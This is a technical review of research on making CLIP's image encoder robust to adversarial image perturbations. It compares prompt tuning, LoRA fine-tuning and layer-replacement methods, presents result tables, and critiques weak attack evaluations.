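Someone with labelled images for a task can train a linear probe or a text prompt on the robust encoder instead of only typing class names. Neither changes the image vectors, so both keep whatever adversarial robustness the encoder has.

Experiments on other models support this. Hua and colleagues trained a linear probe on clean images, using a robust ImageNet encoder, and it classified about a third of Caltech-256 images correctly under attack. Schlarmann and colleagues mention similar 2020 work by Gowal and co-authors, who adversarially trained an encoder without labels and obtained robust classifiers by adding linear heads.

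How much a probe gains probably depends on why the encoder does badly on the task. On Stanford Cars, the robust encoders may still separate the car models, but in directions that no longer line up with the text vectors. A probe could learn the new directions and recover clean accuracy. If adversarial training has instead removed the details that distinguish one car from another, no head can recover them. A probe trained on clean images may also rely on directions in which an attacker can still easily move the embedding. FARE seems the safer starting point in this respect because it limits movement in all directions, while TeCoA concentrates on those that separate ImageNet's classes.

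A probe trained on the original CLIP has a reasonable chance of working on FARE without retraining, as LLaVA's connecting layer did, because FARE's vectors stay fairly close to the original ones. With TeCoA, the probe will probably need retraining.

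## Can learned prompts make CLIP robust?

Learned text prompts can make CLIP more robust on a particular task, but apparently only if the image encoder is already robust. *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2024) started from a robust encoder trained with TeCoA and learned prompts for 11 datasets. Average robust accuracy at 4/255 rose from 10.3% to 27.0%. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, the same method either gave no improvement or collapsed during training. The gain on ImageNet was only about two points, and a prompt learned on some of a dataset's classes can make the model less robust on the others.

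### AdvPT: prompts fitted to stored vectors

AdvPT, the 2023 defence from Zhang and colleagues, is essentially CoOp trained on attacked images:

1. Attack every training image once, with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack pushes the image vector away from its original position without using the class vectors.
2. Run the attacked images through the image encoder and store the resulting vectors.
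3. Set the image encoder aside and train 32 context vectors at the input of the text encoder, so that each class vector matches the stored vectors of its class.

The third step doesn't process any images, so training takes little compute. On OxfordPets, AdvPT took at most a tenth as long as ordinary adversarial training with PGD.

The image encoders were the standard public CLIP models, with no adversarial training. The table gives averages of the paper's figures for eight datasets. RAP is an attack built on a different network, a ResNet-50, and then transferred to CLIP.

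| Image encoder | Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 16/255 (%) | RAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Hand-written | 66.8 | 13.6 | 50.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | AdvPT | 77.0 | 37.0 | 59.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | Hand-written | 73.7 | 29.9 | 61.9 |
| ViT-L/14 | AdvPT | 84.3 | 52.2 | 72.1 |

The impressive-looking results in the PGD column come from the same weak attack that Zhang and colleagues used on their linear probe. The threat model also assumes that the attacker knows both encoders but doesn't know the prompt has been tuned. The 37.0% is therefore accuracy on images that were not optimized against the learned class vectors.

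Two other results suggest caution. Under RAP, AdvPT's accuracy rises by about as much as its clean accuracy does, so the prompt may simply have made CLIP better at the task. And randomly rescaling the attacked images, with no learned prompt at all, brought ViT-B/16 to an average of 58.8% under PGD, well above AdvPT's 37.0%. An attack that rescaling can mostly undo is a poor test of a defence. (Rescaling and AdvPT together reached 74.5%.)

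Zhang and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the match between image and text. Hand-written prompts scored 0.0%, while AdvPT scored about 3% to 30%, depending on the dataset and encoder. If the attack targeted the hand-written prompts, as the threat model implies, an attack on the learned prompt would probably be much more effective against AdvPT.

### APT: a fresh attack at every step

APT, from Li, Guan and colleagues, learns the same kind of context vectors but renews the attack whenever the prompt changes. Write $v$ for the context vectors and $f$ for the frozen image encoder. The two objectives are:

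$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AdvPT:}\quad & \min_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i^{\text{stored}}),\,y_i;\,v\big)\\[4pt]
\text{APT:}\quad & \min_{v}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i;\,v\big)
\end{aligned}$$

In each training step, APT runs the current prompts through the text encoder, attacks a batch of images with three PGD steps against the resulting class vectors, and updates $v$ on the attacked images. Only APT solves the min-max problem of adversarial training, because it computes new attacks as the prompts change. For example, a stored attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards "cat" may stop working once training has moved the boundary between those two classes, but a fresh attack can push the picture towards "wolf" instead.

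Li, Guan and colleagues tested how much this matters with 16 training images per class at 4/255. APT reached 20.2% robust accuracy. When they attacked the training images against a fixed hand-written prompt, which allows the image vectors to be stored and reused, it reached 12.3%, only two points above the hand-written prompt. This suggests that storing attacks gives up most of the possible gain, though it isn't an exact test of AdvPT, whose stored attacks ignore the text. Attacking the prompt vectors along with the image brought no clear further improvement.

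APT's experiments used a ViT-B/32 image encoder that TeCoA had already made robust on ImageNet. The results therefore apply to adapting a robust encoder, whereas AdvPT adapted ordinary CLIP.

### The comparison with visual prompts and "partial fine-tuning"

Li, Guan and colleagues compared two versions of APT with three alternatives on the same robust encoder. One version learns 16 context vectors that all classes share, and the other learns 16 for each class. The table gives clean and robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets, with robustness tested using 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. For ImageNet, "all images" means 100 per class.

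| Training images per class | Hand-written prompts (%) | Adversarial visual prompts (%) | "Partial adversarial fine-tuning" (%) | APT, shared vectors (%) | APT, vectors for each class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.2 / 10.5 | 19.2 / 8.5 | 33.1 / 11.4 | 28.1 / 8.1 |
| 4 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.4 / 10.8 | 32.4 / 13.9 | 41.8 / 15.2 | 41.9 / 14.4 |
| 16 | 33.0 / 10.3 | 32.7 / 11.3 | 51.5 / 22.9 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 54.2 / 20.7 |
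| All images | 33.0 / 10.3 | 34.4 / 13.1 | 54.9 / 27.5 | 54.9 / 24.8 | 59.4 / 27.0 |

The name "partial adversarial fine-tuning" is misleading, because the method is an adversarially trained linear probe. The paper's diagram shows a linear layer on a frozen image encoder, and its appendix confirms that training changes only that layer. The paper didn't test partial fine-tuning in the usual sense.

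With the name corrected, the table compares a learned prompt with a learned head. The prompt does clearly better with one or four images per class, when it benefits from what the text encoder has learned about the class names. The probe might have done better with so few images if it had started from the text vectors, as Wang and colleagues recommend. With 16 images or more, the probe is slightly more robust than either version of APT, but APT with separate vectors for each class has higher clean accuracy than the probe, by 4.5 points when trained on all the images.

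At 1/255, with all the images, the probe reaches 56.9% robust accuracy and class-specific APT reaches 57.1%. The two methods parameterize the class vectors very differently but are almost equally robust at both budgets, as one would expect if the frozen encoder, rather than the head, limits robustness.

The visual prompts were a learned frame of pixels around the image. They added less than three points at 4/255, but the comparison may be unfair because the attacks on their training images were computed without the frame. Adding such a frame after APT raised robust accuracy from 24.8% to 25.3% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

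### What the prompt itself achieves

Some of APT's gain comes from learning the task, which ordinary prompt tuning also does. Li, Guan and colleagues compared APT with CoOp trained on clean images, again with the robust encoder, shared vectors and 16 images per class. APT was more robust on every dataset, by 3.5 to 16.8 points, and its clean accuracy was 1.3 to 7.9 points lower. The average difference implies that CoOp's robust accuracy was about 13%. Clean prompt tuning accounts for roughly three points of APT's ten-point gain over hand-written prompts, and training on attacked images accounts for the other seven.

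Learning very few parameters can achieve much of this improvement. Placing a single learned vector of 512 numbers before the class name raised average clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy by 8.5 points against perturbations of up to 4/255.

APT's gain also holds under stronger attacks. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, hand-written prompts scored 8.6%, shared vectors 19.7% and class-specific vectors 22.5%. This check matters because later work, from 2024, found that prompt-tuned vision transformers can mask gradients.

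The attack is weaker when the attacker doesn't know the learned prompt. The model with shared vectors had 24.8% robust accuracy when the attack used the learned prompt, but between 35.3% and 37.9% when it used one of six other prompts. Testing a defence only with the wrong prompt can therefore overestimate its robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. AdvPT was probably tested this way.

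Li, Guan and colleagues report that APT failed to beat hand-written prompts on ordinary CLIP, whose encoder is not robust. They suggest that this is partly because APT trains so few parameters. A better explanation seems to be that those parameters are in the text prompt, which cannot change how far an attacker moves the image vector. Hua and colleagues did get some robustness on CIFAR-10 by adversarially training prompts inside ordinary CLIP's image encoder.

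### Prompts in both encoders

FAP, introduced in *Few-Shot Adversarial Prompt Learning on Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024), learns tokens for the image encoder and uses a linear layer to turn them into tokens for the text encoder. MaPLe does the reverse, turning text tokens into image tokens. Because FAP's image tokens change the image vector, the limit on text-only methods doesn't apply to it.

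FAP's loss resembles TRADES, with one unusual addition. Let $z$ and $z'$ be the image vectors of the clean and attacked image, and $p$ and $p'$ the class probabilities that follow from them:

$$L_{\text{FAP}} = L(p,y) + \lambda\,\big(\cos(z,z')+1\big)\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

The first term rewards correct labels on clean images, and the KL term penalizes different predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image. The factor multiplying the KL term shrinks as the vectors of the two versions move apart. FAP therefore encourages clean and attacked images to have different vectors but the same predictions, whereas FARE encourages their vectors to match.

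Zhou, Lin and colleagues argue that forcing the vectors together would lower clean accuracy, and that the text prompts can learn to label both kinds of vector correctly. But the penalty is a product, so it can shrink even if the predictions get no closer. If the cosine similarity falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the factor falls from 1.9 to 1.2, which alone cuts the penalty by 37%.

The paper claims zero-shot robustness comparable to that of the best earlier methods after training on 16 images per ImageNet class, about 1% of the dataset. CAPT, another 2024 method, also uses prompts in both encoders. It guides training with the original CLIP's predictions, which is meant to preserve accuracy on classes outside the training data.

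### Overfitting to the training classes

A user can still add new class names to a learned text prompt, but the robustness doesn't necessarily carry over to them. In *Learning What Not to Learn* (August 2026), Chen, Zhuang and colleagues trained APT on half the classes of Caltech-101 and tracked its loss on attacked images. As training went on, the loss stayed stable for the training classes but rose for the unseen ones. The gap between the losses on attacked and clean images also widened for the unseen classes.

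They blame features that help to classify attacked images of the training classes but are meaningless for other classes. Their toy example has two features. In the training data, the positive class is centred at (1.5, 3.0) and the negative class at (−1.5, −3.0), so the second feature separates them more widely and the model relies on it. For the unseen classes, only the second feature changes sign, so a classifier that depends mostly on it fails on every attacked example.

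Their method, ADAPT (Adversarial Disentangled Prompt Tuning), learns a target prompt, which the final model uses, and two decoy prompts, which it discards after training. (A 2024 defence for vision transformers has the same name.) Each training step has three parts:

1. Attack a batch of images against the target prompt.
2. Pick one decoy at random and train it to classify the attacked images while moving its class vectors away from those of the hand-written prompt. The decoy is supposed to absorb the features that don't generalize.
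3. Train the target prompt on the same attacked images, with two penalties.

The target's loss is:

$$L_{\text{target}} = L(x',y;t) + \beta\,\|t-t_H\|_1 + \lambda\,\cos^2(\bar t,\ \bar t_d)$$

Here $t$, $t_H$ and $t_d$ are the class vectors from the target, hand-written and decoy prompts, and a bar marks an average over classes. The first penalty keeps the target close to the hand-written prompt. The second makes the target's average class vector perpendicular to the decoy's.

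The table shows results after training on half of each dataset's classes, with 16 images per class. All methods start from a ViT-B/32 encoder trained with TeCoA, and each cell gives clean and robust accuracy averaged over 11 datasets.

| Prompt | Training classes, 4/255 (%) | Unseen classes, 4/255 (%) | Unseen classes, 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 44.5 / 14.6 | 42.2 / 16.1 | 55.6 / 41.6 |
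| APT | 58.6 / 27.4 | 30.1 / 11.0 | 44.0 / 31.7 |
| ADAPT, text only | 60.0 / 27.5 | 39.0 / 15.7 | 51.0 / 38.0 |
| FAP | 58.0 / 28.0 | 39.8 / 16.2 | 56.6 / 43.3 |
| ADAPT, both encoders | 56.8 / 28.5 | 41.4 / 17.8 | 61.2 / 45.9 |

APT nearly doubles robust accuracy on the training classes but loses about a third of it on unseen classes. The loss was extreme on EuroSAT, where hand-written prompts gave 22.4% robust accuracy on the five unseen classes and APT gave 5.3%. APT's clean accuracy on those classes was 12.0%, below the 20% that random guessing would give.

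ADAPT repairs most of this damage. But at both budgets, its text-only version still does slightly worse on unseen classes than the hand-written prompt it started from. Only the methods with prompts in both encoders match or beat hand-written prompts in robust accuracy on unseen classes. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, that advantage nearly disappears. On unseen classes from ten datasets, hand-written prompts scored 13.2%, FAP 12.2% and the version of ADAPT with prompts in both encoders 13.8%.

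Training length may explain some of the differences between the text-only and joint methods. With 16 images per class, Chen and colleagues trained APT and text-only ADAPT for up to 200 epochs on most datasets, but FAP and joint ADAPT for only ten. They found that the problem grows with longer training, so stopping APT earlier might have helped it too.

### Why the decoys help is less clear

Chen and colleagues removed parts of ADAPT to see which ones mattered. Removing the penalty against the decoys lowered robust accuracy on unseen classes at 4/255 from 15.7% to 13.2%. Removing the penalty for moving away from the hand-written prompt instead lowered it to 12.5%. APT, which has neither penalty, scored 11.0%. So each penalty helps on its own, and staying near the hand-written prompt helps slightly more.

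The explanation based on separating features has a weakness. The decoy penalty acts only on the average class vector, and this average adds the same amount to every class's score. Writing each class vector as $t_k=\bar t+d_k$ gives:

$$z\cdot t_k - z\cdot t_j = z\cdot(d_k-d_j)$$

The average $\bar t$ cancels when the model compares classes, so making it perpendicular to the decoy's average doesn't directly stop the model from using the decoy's features to tell classes apart. The penalty can still have an indirect effect because all the class vectors depend on the same learned context.

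The paper also offers a guarantee for unseen classes. It splits each image vector into a meaningful part and a shortcut part of length at most $B$. Suppose the hand-written class vectors classify the meaningful part correctly by a margin of at least $\gamma$, except with probability $\zeta$. Then the target prompt's error rate is at most $\zeta$ if:

$$\gamma > 2\,\epsilon_{\text{sem}} + 2B\,\epsilon_U$$

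Here $\epsilon_{\text{sem}}$ is the furthest that any class vector has moved from its hand-written version, and $\epsilon_U$ is the largest shortcut component in any class vector. The proof is sound, but its assumptions imply that hand-written prompts already classify at least a fraction $1-\zeta$ of the images correctly. Hand-written prompts average 16.1% accuracy on images of unseen classes attacked at 4/255, so $\zeta$ would have to be at least about 84% there. The theorem describes when a learned prompt keeps the robustness of a hand-written one, but gives no reason to expect the learned prompt to be more robust.

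### How much prompts add on ImageNet and elsewhere

Prompt methods show only small differences when they are tested on the same classes they were trained on. The table gives Chen and colleagues' ImageNet results with 16 training images per class. The encoder is again a ViT-B/32 trained with TeCoA, and the perturbation budget is 4/255.

| Prompt | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
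| Hand-written (TeCoA alone) | 40.11 | 10.14 |
| APT | 41.06 | 12.02 |
| FAP | 40.32 | 12.06 |
| ADAPT, text only | 41.34 | 12.02 |
| ADAPT, both encoders | 38.20 | 12.22 |

Most of the 12% robust accuracy comes from TeCoA, since ordinary CLIP has almost none at this perturbation budget. Learned prompts add about two points. FAP leads APT and text-only ADAPT by 0.04 points, or 20 of the 50,000 validation images, which is far too few to rank the methods.

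Learned prompts have less room to improve results on ImageNet than on other datasets, because TeCoA had already trained the encoder on ImageNet against a hand-written prompt. On half the classes of Stanford Cars at 1/255, APT raised clean accuracy from 27.9% to 63.9% and robust accuracy from 14.8% to 40.5%. The robust encoder must therefore still have separated many of the car models, even though their image vectors no longer matched their names.

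Chen and colleagues report that the four learned methods reach a harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy between 28.4% and 30.1% over all 11 datasets at 4/255, with 16 images per class. With one image per class, the range is 17.4% to 20.0%, compared with 16.3% for hand-written prompts.

Robust accuracy depends much more on the encoder than on which of these methods is used. On the training classes of ten datasets at 4/255, APT reached 26.2% robust accuracy with the TeCoA encoder and 35.5% with a FARE encoder of the same size. With a larger ViT-L/14 trained with TeCoA, it reached 59.9%. The four learned methods differed by about one point on the small TeCoA encoder.

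Chen and colleagues report 35.4% robust accuracy for APT on an OpenCLIP encoder that they describe as pretrained on LAION-2B. The encoder probably also had some adversarial training, since the result would otherwise contradict Li, Guan and colleagues' finding that APT fails on ordinary CLIP.

### Prompts carried to other datasets

A prompt learned on ImageNet transfers better than one learned on half of a small dataset, probably because ImageNet's 1,000 classes allow fewer shortcuts. In Li, Guan and colleagues' test at 4/255, a single shared vector trained on 100 images per class raised average robust accuracy on ten other datasets from 10.4% to 12.1%, and clean accuracy from 31.4% to 32.5%. When Chen and colleagues trained APT with 16 images per class and 16 vectors, robust accuracy rose only from 10.9% to 11.7%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. All four learned methods they tested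 had lower clean accuracy than the hand-written prompts.

Prompt vectors shared across classes are also more robust under distribution shift than separate parameters for each class. Li, Guan and colleagues trained on ImageNet with 16 images per class and attacked images from ImageNet-Sketch at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was 8.0% for APT with shared vectors, 7.2% for hand-written prompts, 5.1% for the adversarial linear probe and 4.8% for APT with class-specific vectors. The probe had been the most robust of the four on ImageNet itself, at 12.9%.

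A user who needs robustness on a fixed set of classes and has plenty of labelled images can therefore choose class-specific prompt vectors or a linear probe. If the classes will change or the images will be unfamiliar, a short shared prompt is safer, and the hand-written prompt is still competitive.

### Prompts made of real words

The vectors APT learns don't correspond to sensible text. The nearest words to its 16 vectors for ImageNet include "optimizing", "daisies" and "artillery". PFPT (2025) instead chooses prompts from real words, which a person can read and type into any CLIP model.

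Searching over real words gives less freedom than learning vectors, because each word has one fixed vector, which a learned prompt could copy. Li, Guan and colleagues tested six fixed prompts. Four were ordinary prompts, ranging from the class name alone to the class name preceded by "this is a photo of a", and their robust accuracy was between 10.0% and 10.6%. A prompt of random letters had 8.5%. Ordinary rephrasing therefore has far less effect than APT's learned vectors, although they didn't search for good wordings, and a systematic search could find larger differences.

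### A new prompt for every test image

TAPT (2024), TAME (2026) and *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (2026) fit prompts to each test image, so the prompts can't overfit to a set of training classes as APT's does. Test images have no labels, so these methods need another signal, such as whether the model makes the same prediction for random crops of the image. A method that only makes the model more confident could reinforce an error, because attacked images are often misclassified with high confidence.

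The main drawback of tuning a prompt for each image is slower inference. With a fixed prompt, a user computes the class vectors once and then needs one pass through the image encoder per image. Chen and colleagues measured about 1.7 milliseconds per image for both APT and text-only ADAPT. A method that tunes a text prompt for each ImageNet image has to run 1,000 class prompts through the text encoder, backpropagate through it, and run all 1,000 again with the updated prompt, even if it makes only one update. Tuning only the image prompt avoids rerunning the text encoder but still needs at least one extra forward and backward pass through the image encoder.

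By comparison, ADAPT needs extra time and memory only during training. Training on half of ImageNet's classes took 9.7 hours and about 27 GB of memory, compared with 5.8 hours and 11 GB for APT.

Tuning at test time also complicates the attack. An attacker who knows the procedure can look for a change to the image that still fools CLIP after the prompt adapts to it. Testing only with images attacked before the tuning starts would repeat the problem with AdvPT's evaluation, in which the attacker didn't know about the learned prompt.

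## Is it enough to change a small part of the image encoder?

Training a small share of the image encoder's parameters can make CLIP more robust, but where those parameters are seems to matter more than how many there are. AdvCLIP-LoRA, which trains about half a million parameters spread over every layer, withstands attacks much better than ordinary LoRA. Experiments on older convolutional networks suggest that retraining only the last layers doesn't make a model robust. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Makes VLMs Robust?* that almost all of a robust CLIP encoder's robustness comes from its first few layers, but their results under attack look suspiciously good, so they don't settle the question.

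### AdvCLIP-LoRA: small changes at every depth

*Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* introduced AdvCLIP-LoRA in 2025. It freezes CLIP's weights $W_0$ and trains only the low-rank matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(x_i+\delta,\ y_i;\ W_0+BA\big)$$

The updates have rank 2 and apply to both encoders, and the text encoder still produces the class vectors. If every attention and MLP matrix in CLIP ViT-B/16 gets an update, the model has 552,960 trainable parameters, about 0.4% of its total.

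Each training iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images and add the current perturbation $\delta$ to them.
2. Move $\delta$ in the direction that raises the average loss, and project it back into the budget. Repeat this $\tau$ times.
3. Update $A$ and $B$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and keep $\delta$ as the starting point for the next iteration.

As written, the algorithm uses one perturbation for all the images, whereas ordinary adversarial training finds a separate one for each. Sharing the perturbation makes the training attack weaker. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the loss by 0.2 on one image and lowers it by 0.2 on another. Making the same change to both images leaves the average loss unchanged, but brightening the pixel in the first and darkening it in the second raises the average by 0.2.

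The paper proves that the algorithm reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss is at most $\epsilon$ within a number of iterations proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. The proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave in $\delta$, meaning it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere. There is no reason to expect this of a deep network like CLIP. A small gradient also doesn't imply a low loss, so the theorem doesn't guarantee robust accuracy.

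### Results on eight datasets

The training budget was 10, presumably on the 0–255 scale. The tests used FGSM, a single-step gradient attack, at the same budget, and 20-step PGD at a budget of only 2. The table gives averages over eight datasets, calculated from the paper's ViT-B/16 results with $\tau=6$.

| Training images per class | Method | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM, 10/255 (%) | PGD, 2/255 (%) |
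|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary LoRA | 78.1 | 20.6 | 8.3 |
| 1 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 63.2 | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| 4 | Ordinary LoRA | 81.2 | 20.5 | 8.9 |
| 4 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 79.6 | 61.3 | 59.8 |
| 16 | Ordinary LoRA | 85.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 |
| 16 | AdvCLIP-LoRA | 83.8 | 61.2 | 67.0 |

With 16 images per class, adversarial training raises accuracy under PGD by 57 points and lowers clean accuracy by about one point. With a single image per class, it lowers clean accuracy by 15 points and adds much less robustness. Updating the perturbation more often increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet with 16 images per class, raising $\tau$ from 1 to 10 increased accuracy under PGD from 30.2% to 57.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 72.0% to 67.0%. The paper also reports large robustness gains with ViT-B/32.

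The FGSM figures are too high, because true robust accuracy at 10/255 can't exceed accuracy under PGD at the smaller budget of 2/255. With one image per class, FGSM therefore overestimates robust accuracy by at least 24 points.

The PGD attack may be fairly weak too. It left ordinary LoRA with 31% accuracy on Caltech-101, whereas Xing and colleagues measured about 15% for the original CLIP ViT-B/32 at half the budget. AdvCLIP-LoRA also reached 57.6% on ImageNet at best, well above the 41.5% of the best ViT-B/32 encoder in Cui and colleagues' comparison at 2/255, even though that encoder was trained on all of ImageNet. The larger ViT-B/16 encoder probably explains only part of the difference.

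### The comparison with prompt tuning

AdvCLIP-LoRA's advantage over adversarial prompt tuning is harder to judge. With ViT-B/32 and 16 images per class, the paper reports higher clean accuracy than APT, FAP, adversarially trained MaPLe and two other prompt methods. But the figures for these baselines come from *Evolution-based Region Adversarial Prompt Learning for Robustness Enhancement in Vision-Language Models* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025), so the methods may not all have used the same encoder or faced the same attack.

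The encoder could explain much of the difference. AdvCLIP-LoRA starts from ordinary CLIP, while APT's original experiments used an encoder that TeCoA had already made robust. With hand-written prompts and ViT-B/32, that encoder scores about 40% on clean ImageNet images, compared with about 60% for ordinary CLIP. The AdvCLIP-LoRA paper notes that the robust prompt methods are sometimes less accurate than zero-shot CLIP, as we would expect if those methods started from a robust encoder.

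Jia and colleagues' own method, ER-APT, improves the attack used to train the prompts. It updates several candidate perturbations for each image with gradients, keeps the one-third that raise the loss most, and creates new candidates by adding noise to these or averaging pairs of them. Jia and colleagues report better robustness than earlier prompt methods, but AdvCLIP-LoRA was not tested with this training attack. A fair comparison would train prompts and LoRA from the same encoder with the same attack.

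### Does the text encoder need to change?

AdvCLIP-LoRA changes both encoders, which may not be the best choice if the attacker can change only the image. *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, the 2026 paper on adversarial training with captions, found that training the image encoder alone gave significantly better results than also training the text encoder or training all of CLIP's modules. The paper suggests that the larger updates distort the text encoder unnecessarily, since the attacked images pass only through the image encoder.

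Zhou, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, got better results from training both encoders. Their method, MMCoA, trains the image encoder on attacked images and the text encoder on class descriptions with words replaced to mislead the model. When they trained and tested on the same dataset with image attacks only, MMCoA beat TeCoA by about five points on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but was about one point worse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With attacked text, the gap on ImageNet was much larger, with MMCoA at 41.3% and TeCoA at 15.8%.

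These results don't necessarily conflict. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* aims for robustness on datasets that the model hasn't trained on, where changing the text encoder could do more harm than when CLIP is adapted to one fixed task.

### Replacing the layers of a robust encoder

LoRA's small updates reach every layer, so we can't tell from its success which layers need to change. To study this, Nie and colleagues replaced the parts of an ordinary CLIP image encoder with the corresponding parts of a FARE or TeCoA encoder, starting at the input. They tested the hybrid after each replacement, without further training.

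On Caltech-256 at 4/255, replacing only the patch embedding, which turns patches into tokens, raised FARE's robust accuracy from 0% to 55.0%. Also replacing the first block's attention step raised it to 80.7%, and later replacements added little. In ViT-B/16, those two parts would contain about 3 million of the image encoder's 86 million parameters. The same pattern appeared with TeCoA and on four other datasets of everyday objects.

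The deeper layers seemed to hurt accuracy on datasets that differ more from ImageNet, the dataset both robust encoders were trained on. On Flowers-102, Food-101 and Stanford Cars, clean and robust accuracy both fell as more of the middle and late layers came from the robust encoder. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. On ImageNet, replacing the early layers raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, so the early layers account for some of the trade-off even in this experiment.

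Other measurements also show that adversarial training changes the first layers a great deal. FARE's patch embedding responds more to low frequencies (broad shapes) and less to high frequencies (fine textures) than ordinary CLIP's. The output of FARE's first attention step hardly depends on the image. For pairs of unrelated photographs, these outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.985, compared with 0.37 in ordinary CLIP. Information about the image still gets past this step through the block's shortcut connection. These measurements don't involve an attack, but they don't prove that the changes cause the robustness.

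### R-Adapt

Nie and colleagues then tried to imitate these two changes while keeping all of CLIP's weights frozen. Their method, R-Adapt, blurs the image slightly with a filter that weakens high frequencies. It also changes the output $h$ of the first attention step:

$$\hat h = \alpha A + \beta h$$

The anchor $A$ is a fixed array with the same shape as $h$, which would be 197 × 768 = 151,296 numbers in ViT-B/16. One way to obtain it is to feed a plain white image into CLIP, or into a robust encoder such as FARE, and record the output of the first attention step. With an anchor from FARE, $\alpha=1.2$ and $\beta=0$, so the output of this step no longer depends on the image.

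A trained version, R-Adapt+, learns the anchor from 2,000 ImageNet images attacked at 4/255, with $\alpha=0.8$ and $\beta=0.2$. The user can apply the same anchor to every later task.

Nie and colleagues tested R-Adapt on 18 datasets, 16 of them for zero-shot classification. The table gives the averages for those 16. APGD, which is part of AutoAttack, is a version of PGD that sets its step size automatically.

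| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD, 4/255 (%) | APGD, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 69.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from CLIP | 66.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 |
| TeCoA | 49.6 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from TeCoA | 65.5 | 49.3 | 53.8 |
| FARE | 56.2 | 53.7 | 52.8 |
| R-Adapt, anchor from FARE | 64.5 | 53.8 | 55.6 |
| R-Adapt+ | 67.0 | 53.5 | 57.2 |

By these figures, R-Adapt+ keeps nearly all of CLIP's clean accuracy and is about as robust as FARE under PGD. The version that uses an anchor from CLIP appears to gain 39 points of robust accuracy without training.

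In retrieval on Flickr30k, R-Adapt+ ranked a correct caption first for 83.6% of clean images and 77.5% of images attacked at 4/255, compared with 78.3% and 77.3% for FARE. In LLaVA, a larger model, it raised the share of captions that named the original object in COCO images attacked at 16/255 from 21.3% to 38.7%. Training the anchor at 16/255 as well raised the share to 85.3%.

### Reasons to doubt the attack results

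The attacks barely affect the TeCoA and FARE encoders. APGD at 4/255 lowers TeCoA's accuracy by only 1.4 points and FARE's by 3.4. In Cui and colleagues' tests with ViT-B/32 at the same budget, TeCoA fell from 37.5% to 14.0% and FARE from 47.7% to 17.9%. Jiang and colleagues trained TeCoA on TinyImageNet, and ten steps of PGD at 4/255 cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 65.2% to 11.8%. Differences in training data and encoder size are unlikely to explain why the drops are so much larger in these other tests.

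Some of the results also change too little as the perturbation budget grows. Under the CW attack, R-Adapt with a FARE anchor scores 59.8% at 1/255 and 59.6% at both 2/255 and 4/255. Even undefended CLIP scores 27.7% at both 2/255 and 4/255 under FAB, the part of AutoAttack that searches for the smallest successful change. The paper's main table labels its robustness results "AutoAttack", but they match the figures the paper gives elsewhere for APGD alone.

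One possible explanation is that Nie and colleagues created the attacked images using ordinary CLIP and then tested the other models on them. Such images would fool ordinary CLIP completely but have much less effect on a model with different early layers. The paper doesn't establish whether this happened or describe an adaptive attack on R-Adapt.

If it did happen, the replacement experiment would be misleading too. Replacing the first layers changes the activations that reach the rest of the network, so an attack designed for ordinary CLIP could fail even if a new attack on the hybrid would succeed. Robust accuracy would then appear to rise sharply after one or two replacements.

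The blurring filter should also offer little protection against an attacker who knows about it. The filter alone raised robust accuracy on Caltech-256 from 0% to 57.5%, but at the paper's default setting, it preserves about 97% of the strength of a pattern that repeats ten times across the image. An attacker who computes gradients through the filter can concentrate the adversarial change in patterns like this.

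### First layers or last layers?

A direct test has to train the early and late layers separately. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) did this with two types of convolutional network, VGG and ResNet. They divided each network into six modules, chose a cut-off, and retrained everything before or after it from random starting values while keeping the rest frozen.

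On CIFAR-10, with training and test attacks at 8/255, adversarially retraining the early modules of an ordinary network made it robust, but retraining only the late modules did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness and hardly changed its clean accuracy. These models were tested with 200 steps of PGD.

*Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) found something similar in VGG-16 by adding adversarial noise to the activations of chosen layers during training. Noise in the shallow layers improved robustness more than noise in the deep ones.

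The early layers probably have an advantage because a small perturbation still looks different from the shape of an object at that stage, so they can suppress the perturbation without losing the shape. By the late layers, the perturbation has already altered the features that the model uses to recognise the object. The fact that early layers act before a perturbation has grown doesn't fully explain their advantage. Suppose each of 12 layers enlarges a perturbation by a factor of 1.5, for a total factor of about 130. If training stops four of the layers from enlarging it, the total falls to about 26, whether those are the first four or the last four.

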